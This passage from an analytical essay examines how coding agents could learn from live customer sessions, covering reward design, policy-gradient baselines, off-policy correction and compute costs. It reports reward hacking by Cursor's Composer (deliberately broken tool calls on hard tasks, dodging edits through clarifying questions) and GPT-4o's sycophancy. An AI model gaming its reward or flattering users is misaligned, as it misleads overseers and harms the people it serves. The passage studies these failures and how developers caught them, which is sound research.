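Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and the team fine-tuned smaller models on the results. With conversations from everyday use, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions when trained on answers written with the complaint in view, and 6.38 when trained on answers written without it. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, training on the answers informed by complaints lowered the model's score from 26.0 before fine-tuning to 23.4, while training on the other answers raised it to 28.0. One explanation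 the team offers is that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such studies underrate feedback because they use models as judges. They had models revise answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing it raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. They then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the complaint had solved the problem. It chose the successful revision in only 34% of the Gemini 3 Flash cases and 54% of the Qwen cases.

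The figures from real conversations call for some caution because a model also decided whether each complaint had been resolved, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is firmer for answers the researchers had deliberately corrupted, because the right correction was known and agreement with humans was much higher, at 0.81. On those answers, feedback raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. All these tests used feedback to revise individual answers without changing the model's weights, so they do not show that training on the feedback would work equally well.

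The corrupted answers also show how much information is lost when a complaint is reduced to a single number. Telling Gemini 3 Flash how to fix the error raised its success rate by 9.3 percentage points, while telling it only that there was an error raised it by 3.4. A reward of −1 contains about as much information as the second message, so the result supports OpenClaw-RL's use of hints.

Even accurate feedback from one user may be wrong for others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model classified only 47.9% of the complaints in the real conversations they studied as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. A developer who updates one model using feedback from all its customers has to filter out the rest, or individual tastes will affect everyone's agent.

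### Composer's reward failures

Cursor found two faults in Composer's rewards. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing because the example is discarded. Discarding broken calls can still make them more common, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1. As updates make honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, actions that aren't penalized become more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples, which removed their advantage.

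Because of the other fault, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Without intervention, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. It has not published either version of the function.

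Cursor Tab can also avoid a penalty by making no suggestion, but above the 25% threshold its reward favors making one. Composer's reward evidently had no such threshold. Meta's thumbs-up ratings had the opposite flaw and undervalued clarifying questions. How often an agent asks questions may therefore depend as much on which reactions the developer counts as on what customers need.

### User approval and the GPT-4o episode

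On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

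Meta's weights show how an added reward can have this effect. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, helpfulness has 70% of the total. Adding hearts at 0.3 reduces helpfulness's share to 54%, even though the original weights are unchanged.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive reactions. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both largely measured whether people liked the answers.

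By Sunday 27 April, early use and internal signals, including user feedback, had shown OpenAI that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

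The episode shows that a model can do well with users in a test and still be bad for them. Ratings may not have been the only cause of the problem. The update also changed memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended work, is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated benchmark just gets a higher score, whereas customers who need the work done are less likely to accept the result, so each attempted hack alerts the developer to a problem.

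The reply is convincing for faults that customers notice. If the retry loop still fails, the customer will say so or undo the edit, even if the agent has found a way to pass a simulated test. But a complaint can only correct the agent if it affects the reward. Cursor was discarding examples with broken tool calls, so any annoyance they caused could not count against Composer. Cursor's staff caught the fall in editing through monitoring.

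Customer feedback is much less useful for correcting faults that customers like. Users in OpenAI's A/B test approved of the sycophantic model, and Meta's users gave more hearts to a more effusive chatbot. Users' objections did help OpenAI notice the problem with GPT-4o, but only after its full release. Jackson and colleagues write that increasing the reward must produce a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". Even a reward that did so would not be enough if what users want in the moment is bad for them later.

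Customers can't see some faults. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code in SWE-chat before and after each commit. Vibe-coded work introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per committed line as code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as code they wrote together with the agent. Yet users kept more of the agent's output when vibe coding than when they shared the writing. Rewarding kept code would therefore have favoured the sessions with less secure code. The comparison doesn't show that vibe coding caused the vulnerabilities, since people may choose it for different projects, and a scanner can raise false alarms. Still, a simulated test with a scanner could catch vulnerabilities that satisfied customers wouldn't notice.

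A developer can make such problems easier to find by recording several reactions separately. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts several user behaviours at different delays, instead of a single positive reaction. If immediate approval rises while a later behaviour gets worse, the developer can see the conflict and adjust their weights in the reward. This works only if users eventually do something that reveals the fault.

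Cursor expects that as agents take on longer tasks in the background, customers will respond every few hours or less often, but will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should expose more of the faults that appear only when the whole program runs. But code with a security hole that nobody has yet exploited would still earn the full reward.

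## Learning from one attempt per request

When a customer asks an agent to fix the retry loop, the agent makes one attempt. A laboratory that uses the same request as a training task can run the agent on it many times, score every attempt and reinforce what the better ones did differently. Cursor does this in its simulated training, with a fixed number of attempts at each problem. Live sessions rarely allow such a comparison, so the developer needs another way to judge whether a result was good for that request.

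### The policy gradient with a baseline

Lambert gives a fuller version of the update rule, known as the policy gradient with a baseline:

∇J = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the policy's expected reward from an episode, and E is an average over episodes that the policy produces. Gₜ is the reward from action t to the end of the episode. The baseline b(sₜ) is usually an estimate of the reward expected in situation sₜ, before the agent chooses its action. The difference Gₜ − b(sₜ) is the advantage, which corresponds to Ψ in the shorter rule.

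Subtracting a baseline from the score does not change the average update, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. The probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, so if every action got the same score, the updates would average to zero. But a good baseline makes individual updates much less noisy.

Suppose half of an agent's requests are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Success earns 1 and failure 0. The variance of the update grows roughly with the average squared advantage, which is 0.5 with no baseline. Subtracting the average reward of the whole batch (0.5) reduces it to 0.25, and subtracting each request's own chance of success reduces it to 0.09. For an equally precise update, the developer would need about 2.8 times as many sessions with the batch average as with the per-request baseline, and about 5.6 times as many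 with no baseline.

### A group of one

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, gets its baseline from other attempts at the same task. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the formula, which also includes a small constant to prevent division by zero:

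advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a laboratory runs eight attempts at the retry-loop bug and two succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure −0.58, so the update makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the two successful attempts, such as opening the translated code.

With a single attempt, the group mean is that attempt's own reward. The advantage is therefore zero whether the attempt succeeds (1 − 1) or fails (0 − 0), and the model learns nothing. The same happens in a laboratory when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail.

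Running the request again later would not fully solve the problem. The developer would need a copy of the customer's project as it was at the start, and the customer would still have reacted to only one attempt. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes the same difficulty in recommendation. Showing someone an item changes their state, so the system cannot go back and try a different item on the same person.

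### Substitutes for the group

The substitute that takes the least compute is the average reward of the whole batch. It treats a success on an easy request the same as a success on a hard one, which makes the updates noisier. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) improves on it by giving each request its own weighted average of the other requests' rewards. On mathematics problems, its estimates of expected reward had 69% less squared error than the batch average. Its estimates from one attempt per problem were also more accurate than group averages from eight attempts.

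But BASIS needs an initial rough estimate of each problem's difficulty, which it gets by running a reference model on every problem in advance. A developer can't do that for a request nobody has sent yet. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) has a similar limitation because it keeps a running record of the model's success on each prompt, which only helps if the same prompt comes back. For live traffic, a developer could perhaps average the model's success over similar requests, such as bug reports in the same programming language.

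A learned value estimate, or critic, predicts from the session so far how much reward is still to come. Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, get this prediction from the agent's own model. They reserve two entries in its vocabulary, which the agent never writes, and use the difference between the scores the model gives them. In the simplest form, without discounting, the advantage of a turn is:

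advantage of turn t = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is any reward that arrives during the turn, and V is the critic's predicted value before or after the turn. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 when the retry-loop request arrives and 0.7 once the agent has found the fault in the translated code. The turn in which the agent found it gets an advantage of 0.4, long before the customer has reacted. If the agent then follows one of the unrelated warnings and the prediction falls to 0.6, that turn gets −0.1. A critic can therefore score separate steps within a single attempt, which neither a batch average nor GRPO does.

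Liang and colleagues tested SAPO on simulated household tasks and online shopping. It outperformed GRPO and matched a method with a separate critic, while taking about 23% less time per training round than the latter. Any critic is weakest at the start of training, when its predictions are poor. *Li²SAO* (2026) addresses this by training the critic on small groups of attempts before switching to single ones. In its experiments, the critic helped with long tool use but added little to single-turn reasoning, which is encouraging for coding agents. A company with a simulator could first train its critic in it, though the critic would still have to learn how real customers react.

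A developer could also form a group of two by giving the customer two answers to the same request. In the leave-one-out method that Lambert describes, each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others. If the chosen answer earns 1 and the other 0, their advantages are 1 and −1. This would be practical for short answers. An agent that edits files would need two copies of the project and about twice the serving compute, and the customer would have two sets of changes to review. An ordinary A/B test doesn't provide these pairs, because its two groups of customers send different requests.

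A model can learn from a correction to its response without attempting the request again. OpenClaw-RL's hint method, for example, compares the same model's word choices with and without a customer's correction. *MIMESIS* (2026) similarly turns a simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual responses. It can also sample whole groups of conversations with that user. Real customers reveal only what they write, so a live system would have less material for such notes.

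### Stale data and importance weights

Once an update changes the model, the existing logs are no longer on-policy. Jain explains that Cursor deploys each new Tab model to collect fresh data before calculating the next update. The alternative is importance weighting, which multiplies each logged action's weight by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one.

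Suppose an agent can start on a bug by editing the code immediately, which earns a reward of 0.6 on average, or by reading the logs first, which earns 1. The old checkpoint edited immediately in 80 of 100 sessions, while the current one does so half the time.

| | Edit at once | Read the logs first |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sessions with the old checkpoint | 80 | 20 |
| Total reward in those sessions | 48 | 20 |
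| Importance weight | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Weighted total | 30 | 50 |

Without weights or a baseline, the update reinforces editing at once by 48 and reading the logs by 20, so it makes the worse action more likely. The weighted totals are the rewards the current checkpoint would receive in 100 sessions of its own, and they move the model in the right direction. Subtracting the old sessions' average reward of 0.68 from each reward would also correct the direction in this example, but without weights the update would be only 64% as large as it should be.

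The weights add noise, since 20 sessions now represent 50. The noise gets much worse in long sessions because the weights of successive actions multiply. If the current policy is 10% more likely to take each of 50 logged actions, the session's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If it is 10% less likely to take each one, the weight is about 0.005. A few sessions can then dominate the batch. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) trains a music recommender on old listening sessions and limits the number of factors multiplied for each action, which reduces the variance but makes the correction less exact.

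Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another widely used method, clips the weights instead. With a clipping range of 0.2, it stops encouraging a good action once the action's weight exceeds 1.2 and stops discouraging a bad one once the weight falls below 0.8. In the example, reading the logs has a weight of 2.5 and editing at once has a weight of 0.625, so with the 0.68 baseline the old sessions would contribute nothing to the update. Clipping makes stale data safer largely by discarding it, so the developer still needs fresh sessions.

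### Why Cursor wants fresh data and large batches

Jackson and colleagues say that off-policy training would make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose a checkpoint asks customers too many questions and receives many complaints. The next update reduces the questions to a sensible number. If the developer keeps training on the old complaints, the agent may stop asking questions even when it should ask them.

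Even fresh data is noisy. Suppose customers keep 60% of edits, and a habit that appears in half the sessions raises that rate by one percentage point. In a batch of 100 sessions, the difference in rates between sessions with and without the habit has a standard error of about 10 points, far larger than the effect. With 40,000 sessions, the standard error falls to half a point. At 100,000 tokens a session, that would be 4 billion tokens, in line with the billions Cursor collects each cycle.

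These two aims conflict, since a larger batch takes longer to collect and the model can't improve in the meantime. Heavy traffic eases the conflict. A product with a hundredth of Cursor's traffic would need about three weeks to collect what Cursor collects in five hours.

### How serving differs from generating rollouts

Gholipour and colleagues compare serving customers with generating rollouts for training, two tasks that the same software often does. They focus on the cost of rollouts, so the effects on learning in the last column are inferences from their comparison.

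| | Serving customers | Generating rollouts | Effect on deployment learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request arrival | Customers decide what to send and when | The trainer chooses the tasks and launches them in batches | The developer cannot order more practice on a weak skill |
| Task repetition | Requests from different users are generally unrelated | The trainer samples tasks repeatedly and can run several attempts at each | The developer has no group average and no earlier results on the same task |
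| Latency | Each customer expects a prompt answer | The time to finish the whole batch matters most, and the trainer can delay or drop attempts | The agent has less room for extra attempts and slow experiments |
| Model changes | The same weights usually serve many requests | The weights often change after every update | The model gets fewer updates, and each has to pass tests before release |

The developer has some control over the mix of tasks because it can choose among sessions after they happen. It can discard thousands of routine requests and keep the unusual ones, but it can't create a kind of request that customers never make. The mix also depends on when each training cycle ends. Sessions still running then have no final outcome, so a cycle of a few hours may learn mostly from short tasks unless the developer adds the long ones later, when they are somewhat stale.

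The slower rate of updates could matter a lot. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports stable training for about a thousand steps with one attempt per prompt, and better results than an improved version of GRPO. If Cursor made only one update per five-hour cycle, a thousand updates would take about seven months. Cursor does not say how many it makes.

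Gholipour and colleagues list numerical accuracy as another difference. A small discrepancy between two serving programs matters only if it affects the answer, but one between the program that generates a rollout and the program that trains on it can distort the update. Composer 2's base model is a mixture of experts, and the two programs can send the same token to different experts. In simulated training, Cursor records which experts are used during generation and uses the same ones during the update. To match that precision, a live loop would need these records from the servers that answer customers.

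### What live sessions can teach an agent

Real requests are vaguer and larger than the tasks in public benchmarks. In CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of the public benchmark SWE-bench. An agent that learns from customers can get better at judging what a short request means, when to ask a question and which changes people are likely to undo. It makes these judgments in nearly every session, so even a noisy reward can improve them over time.

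Live sessions are less suitable for teaching an agent to do something it almost never does. The policy gradient can reinforce only actions that the agent tries, and it can safely try fewer things with real customers. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that exploration may harm or burden people, or lead them to stop using the system. In a simulated project, an agent can delete the database and learn from the failure without affecting customers.

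Rare successes on hard tasks are also difficult to use. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in G attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. For a task the agent completes once in fifty tries, that is 2% with one attempt, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. Having many customers partly makes up for this. If a thousand customers bring similar tasks, the agent will succeed for about 20 of them. But their projects differ, so it is harder to tell what the agent did right than it would be with 20 successes on the same task. If only one customer brings the task, the developer will most likely see a single failure.

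Long sessions make it harder to credit the right actions. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls and the customer undoes all the work because of a mistake in the third. If the developer applies one reward to the whole session, the other 199 calls receive the same penalty. A good critic would reduce this problem, as would messages from the customer along the way, since each one shows how the work was going at that point. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the agent's complete response to each message as one action, which leaves far fewer decisions to judge than treating each token as an action. But this does not help much when an agent works alone for hours before the customer sees anything. The customer's final verdict may be clearer, as Jackson and colleagues expect, but it covers many more actions.

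### Composer 2's simulated training

Cursor's simulated training avoids several of these limits. Cursor chooses the tasks, and in later stages it gives the model more of the harder ones. It judges difficulty by signs such as the number of turns and the amount of thinking in earlier attempts. It trains on each prompt only once, but the model makes a group of attempts at it. The attempts run in virtual machines, with hundreds of thousands in a single cluster, and Cursor can copy a running machine with its files and memory intact. It also controls the machines' internet access to limit damage outside them.

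Cursor's simulated method applies one final reward to each attempt, so it assigns credit to the steps within an attempt no more precisely than a live loop with one reward per session. Its advantage is that it compares several attempts at the same problem, so failed and successful attempts share the same starting point.

Simulated training also needs human supervision. Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving its own to-do lists unfinished. During training, the model sometimes began to write long reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, even though it had other tools. Cursor watched for changes like these and occasionally added rewards to correct them.

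Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the model it started from. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of work in a command line, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. These gains come from further pretraining and reinforcement learning together, so they don't show how much the simulated sessions contributed. Still, both benchmarks measure whether the model completes tasks, whereas Composer 1.5's live test mostly measured customers' reactions.

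Where developers can simulate the work well, I think simulation is better for teaching an agent to solve difficult problems, and live use is better for teaching it how customers want them solved.

### Whether anyone has measured the gain

No public study appears to isolate the capability an agent gains from deployment learning. Composer 1.5's A/B results show changes in how the product behaved with customers, but better judgement about when to edit could explain them as easily as a new ability to solve problems. OpenClaw-RL's tests of personal agents used simulated users, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* also simulated its online learning. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a full loop that collects episodes from the user's side, extracts lessons, trains the model on them and deploys it again. Isolating the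 gain from such a loop would still require a comparison with the same model trained some other way.

A clean test would compare three copies of one checkpoint, one trained on live sessions, one trained on the same number of simulated sessions, and one left unchanged. Each copy would attempt the same unfamiliar tasks several times. If live training raised only the average score, the agent would have become more reliable at tasks it could already solve. If it also raised the share of tasks solved at least once, that would be evidence of new ability. Cursor already runs its live checkpoints through CursorBench before release, so it may have much of the data for this comparison.

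## What customers pay for and what the developer must still compute

For an agent to learn anything from live sessions, the developer must do computation beyond what its customers' requests required. The amount of extra computation depends mostly on the traffic share f, though scoring and evaluations add to it.

### The cost of one cycle

Take a cycle in which a developer serves D tokens with a model that has N active parameters. By the 2N and 6N rules, serving takes 2ND FLOP and updating takes 6NfD. Adding the other work gives:

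C = 2ND + 6NfD + 2NkfD + 2JgD + 2NE

Here k is the number of extra forward passes over the sessions used for training, J is the number of active parameters in the judging model, g is the fraction of served tokens that the judging model processes, and E is the number of tokens the new checkpoint processes in its evaluations. Sending out the new weights uses network capacity but very little arithmetic, so it has no term.

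D must include each token only once. An agent sends its growing context back to the model with every tool call, and the servers normally reuse stored results from earlier calculations. Suppose a session of 100,000 tokens takes 50 calls with an average context of 50,000 tokens. The billing records would show 2.5 million input tokens, about 25 times the number of new tokens the model had to process. If the stored results have expired, the servers must repeat the calculations. Gholipour and colleagues list this repeated processing among the overheads of agent rollouts.

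The extra passes come from the training method. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard pipeline with four models: the one being trained, a reference model (often an early copy of it), a reward model and a critic. Once an attempt is complete, the last three each process it once. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of company-scale training runs, says this stage includes at least one pass by the model being trained and one by the reference model. The trained model's pass recovers the probabilities needed for importance weights, and the reference model's pass lets the developer penalise drift from the earlier version, as Cursor does in its simulated training.

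| Work | FLOP per token | When the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Update | 6N | Always |
| Old-policy probabilities | 2N | When it makes several updates from one batch, or can't rely on the probabilities its servers logged |
| Reference probabilities | 2N | When it penalises drift from an earlier model |
| Critic as large as the agent | 8N | When it trains a separate model to predict rewards |
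| Judge | 2J, plus whatever the judge writes | When ordinary software can't score the session |

A developer that scores sessions by kept edits and makes one update from each batch may need only 6N of compute per trained token. Adding both probability passes and a judge as large as the agent brings the total to 12N, six times the compute for serving the token. A separate critic raises it to 20N. Learning from written hints, as OpenClaw-RL does, takes one more pass with the hint added. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Cursor used similar text feedback in the simulated training of Composer 2.5.

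Judging can take the most compute of these steps, because the developer may need scores before it can choose which sessions to keep. If a judge as large as the agent reads every session and the developer then trains on 1% of them, scoring takes 2ND, which is as much compute as serving and 33 times as much as the update. Zhou and colleagues note that developers often pick a judge larger than the model it assesses. A developer running a live loop with a small f would therefore do better to filter sessions first with a check that takes little compute, such as whether the customer undid the edit.

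### A cycle of five billion tokens

Jackson and colleagues don't say exactly how many tokens a Composer cycle collects or what share of them Cursor trains on. For illustration, suppose Composer 2, which has 32 billion active parameters, serves 5 billion tokens in a cycle. Suppose also that the update runs at 40% utilisation on chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| | f = 1 | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
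| Serving | 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Updating | 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Chip time for updating | 667 chip-hours | 6.7 chip-hours |
| Average over five hours | 133 chips | 1.3 chips |

Extra passes and judging would at least double the update figures for a developer that needs 12N. Utilisation affects these figures almost as much. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for training language models, and the update with f = 1 would take 1,333 chip-hours at 20% and 444 at 60%.

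Short sessions could push utilisation lower still. In one run that Zhou and colleagues studied, the training stage processed 341 tokens per second on each chip at its fastest step, where samples were 31,280 tokens long, and 0.8 at its slowest, where they were 435 tokens long. With short samples, the chips had too little arithmetic to fill the time they spent exchanging data. Most Composer sessions are still short, so a live loop has to pack many of them together to keep its chips busy. Cursor already packs sequences in its simulated training, where attempts also vary a lot in length.

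The average of 1.3 chips is also misleading because the model is too large to train on two chips. Cursor updates all 1.04 trillion of Composer 2's parameters with Adam, which keeps running averages for every parameter. In a common arrangement, the weights, gradients and averages take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16.6 terabytes here. That would fill the memory of 208 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At f = 1%, those chips would finish the update in about two minutes and could then do other work until the next cycle.

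The timetable also concentrates the work, because to stay on-policy the developer has to finish the update and the tests before collecting the next batch. If only one of the five hours is left for the update, training on every token requires 667 chips for that hour instead of 133 chips for all five.

Evaluation compute doesn't shrink with f, because the developer runs the same tests on each checkpoint however little it learned. If the developer runs 1,000 attempts at benchmark tasks, with 100,000 tokens per attempt, they take 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, two-thirds as much as the update at f = 1%. But the agent has to write its answers step by step, and at 10% utilisation that takes 18 chip-hours, more than twice as many as the update. Cursor also repeats its benchmark several times to reduce noise, and runs a fixed copy of its production software for every evaluation.

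Distributing new weights takes few resources by comparison. In Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor sent new weights to the generating servers after every training step. It sent only the changes from the previous version, which compressed to "a handful of gigabytes" for the whole model, whereas a full copy at one byte per parameter would be about a terabyte. Servers in the United States and Europe each downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights.

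Switching checkpoints in a live product also leaves conversations in progress with stored results from the old weights. The developer can recompute those results, accept a mixture of old and new, or serve both checkpoints until the running sessions finish on the old one.

### Why a quarter of the FLOP can take most of the chip time

A model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To generate each token, the chips must read the active weights from memory. In a 16-bit format, 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3 trillion bytes per second, slightly fewer than an H100, would need about 21 milliseconds to read them. In that time it could perform 2.1 × 10¹³ operations, but one token requires only 6.4 × 10¹⁰. Serving one customer at a time would therefore use 0.3% of the chip's peak rate.

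Servers raise this figure by processing many customers' requests together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. About 33 simultaneous requests would bring the chip to 10% if they used the same weights and nothing else slowed it down. Sharing is less effective in a mixture-of-experts model because different requests need different parts of the model. The chip must also read each conversation's stored context separately.

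An update avoids the problem because the session is already complete. The trainer can process thousands of its tokens in parallel each time it reads the weights. Zhou and colleagues describe generation as usually memory-bound and training as compute-bound. A server can also process the code and messages a customer sends all at once. An agent session contains a lot of such input, so its average utilisation depends on how much of the session the agent wrote.

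Assume that serving averages 10% utilisation and updating 40%. Serving the 5 billion tokens then takes 889 chip-hours, and updating on all of them takes 667. Serving accounts for 25% of their combined FLOP but 57% of their chip-hours. The cost of updating relative to serving is:

ratio in FLOP = 3f

ratio in chip-hours = 3f × (serving utilisation / update utilisation)

When f is 1%, the update adds 3% to the FLOP used for serving but 0.75% to the chip-hours. The developer's finance department would see the 0.75% increase, while an inspector who adds up operations would see 3%.

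The same gap explains why live sessions are attractive for training. A laboratory that uses customers' sessions does not have to generate simulated ones, which saves only a quarter of the FLOP for generation and updating but more than half of the chip time under these assumptions. It also does not have to supply separate machines to run the agent's tools, unless it hosts its customers' agents in the cloud. Composer 2's simulated training used processors in four regions for this, with clusters that could each start more than 500 virtual machines per second.

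Measurements of simulated training support the general pattern. Xi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and varied the limit on answer length from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. With limits above 8,000 tokens, generation took over 70% of the training time. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements that put generation's share at roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. In their own runs, which used requests from a production system, generation took 49% of the average training step, or 58% when the model reasoned at length.

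These shares imply a certain gap in utilisation. If a step consisted only of generating tokens at 2N and training on all of them at 6N, with the same chips doing both, update utilisation would exceed generation utilisation by this factor:

3 × generation's share of time / update's share of time

| Measurement | Generation's share of step time | Implied utilisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues, shorter answers | 49% | 2.9 times |
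| Gholipour and colleagues, long reasoning | 58% | 4.1 times |
| Xi and colleagues, answers beyond 8,000 tokens | Over 70% | Over 7 times |
| Highest figure cited by Gholipour and colleagues | Over 90% | Over 27 times |

The illustrative fourfold gap is in the lower part of this range, but the conversion is rough. Real steps also include scoring and transferring weights, so the update's share is smaller than the remainder, which would make the gap larger. Some methods discard part of what they generate, which would make the gap smaller.

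Live serving may also be more efficient than simulated generation. In synchronous training, chips that finish early wait for the slowest attempt in the batch, and that waiting counts as generation time. Servers with a queue of customers can start on the next request. But they need spare capacity for busy hours and have to answer quickly, which limits how many requests they can process together. The measured shares are good evidence that generation takes a lot of chip time, but they don't measure how fully a commercial coding agent's chips are used.

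Lower numerical precision reduces chip time but not the number of operations. An 8-bit format can ideally double the speed of a 16-bit one, so developers like to use it for generation. Xi and colleagues found that training can collapse when generation uses 8 bits and the update uses 16, because small differences between the two build up over a long answer. When both steps used the same 8-bit calculations, training remained stable, and their 8-billion-parameter model trained 16% faster overall than with 16 bits throughout.

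Cursor applies the same principle to the largest part of Composer 2, which uses a 4-bit format. The forward pass in training matches the one in generation, while the backward pass, which no server has to reproduce, uses 8 bits. In a live loop, choosing a low-precision format for serving customers therefore also constrains how the developer computes the update.

### Who pays for the serving

At list prices, customers' payments can cover the cost of serving the model and perhaps also of training it on their use. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives Composer 2.5's standard prices per million tokens as $0.50 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $2.50 for output. Input and output both take about 2N FLOP per token, so the fivefold price difference between new input and output is consistent with output taking more chip time. It doesn't prove this, because companies also set prices by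 what customers will pay.

Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour. With the utilisation figures above, serving a million tokens costs 36 cents and updating on them costs 27 cents. If nine-tenths of the tokens are new input and one-tenth output, the customer pays 70 cents, plus something for stored input. That covers both costs and leaves 7 cents. At 12N per trained token, updating would cost 53 cents and the developer would lose 19 cents unless stored input made up the difference. At f = 1%, the basic update costs about a quarter of a cent. These figures leave out staff, evaluations, idle chips and the extra cost of long contexts, but they suggest that a developer charging by the token can easily afford to train on a small share of its traffic.

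Many customers don't pay by the token. Cursor's subscriptions start at $20 a month, which would cover serving about 56 million tokens at 36 cents per million. A subscriber who used 10 million tokens would cost $3.60 to serve, and one who used 100 million would cost $36, if the plan allowed it. The heavier user would provide ten times as much training material, and the developer would pay $16 of the cost of serving them. Across all subscribers, fees may still cover the total cost, because light users pay more than it costs to serve them.

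The developer or its paying customers cover the cost of serving free users. Business customers most clearly pay for their own use, but the developer is often not allowed to train on their sessions. Some other users in effect receive the service partly in exchange for letting the developer train on theirs.

Investors can also cover the difference. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and it has since bought the company. A company with a backer of that size can charge less than its serving costs for a long time. It might do so to win customers or to collect their sessions, and outsiders can't tell which from the low price alone.

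Whether the compute used to serve a session counts toward training depends on whether the developer would have served it without the prospect of training on it. If so, the session data was a by-product of serving the customer, and training required additional compute only for scoring, the update and tests. If the developer cut its price or extended a free plan to obtain data, some of the serving compute counts toward training, even though each session answered a real request. The developer may not know how much, because growth and data are both good reasons to have more users.

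Learning may also offset part of the compute it uses by reducing the compute needed to serve the agent. In Cursor's live test of Composer 1.5, latency fell by 10.3%. If it fell only because sessions needed proportionally less chip time, the saving would be far larger than the 0.75% that an update with f = 1% adds. Cursor doesn't say why latency fell, and it can fall for other reasons.

### What EU law counts as training

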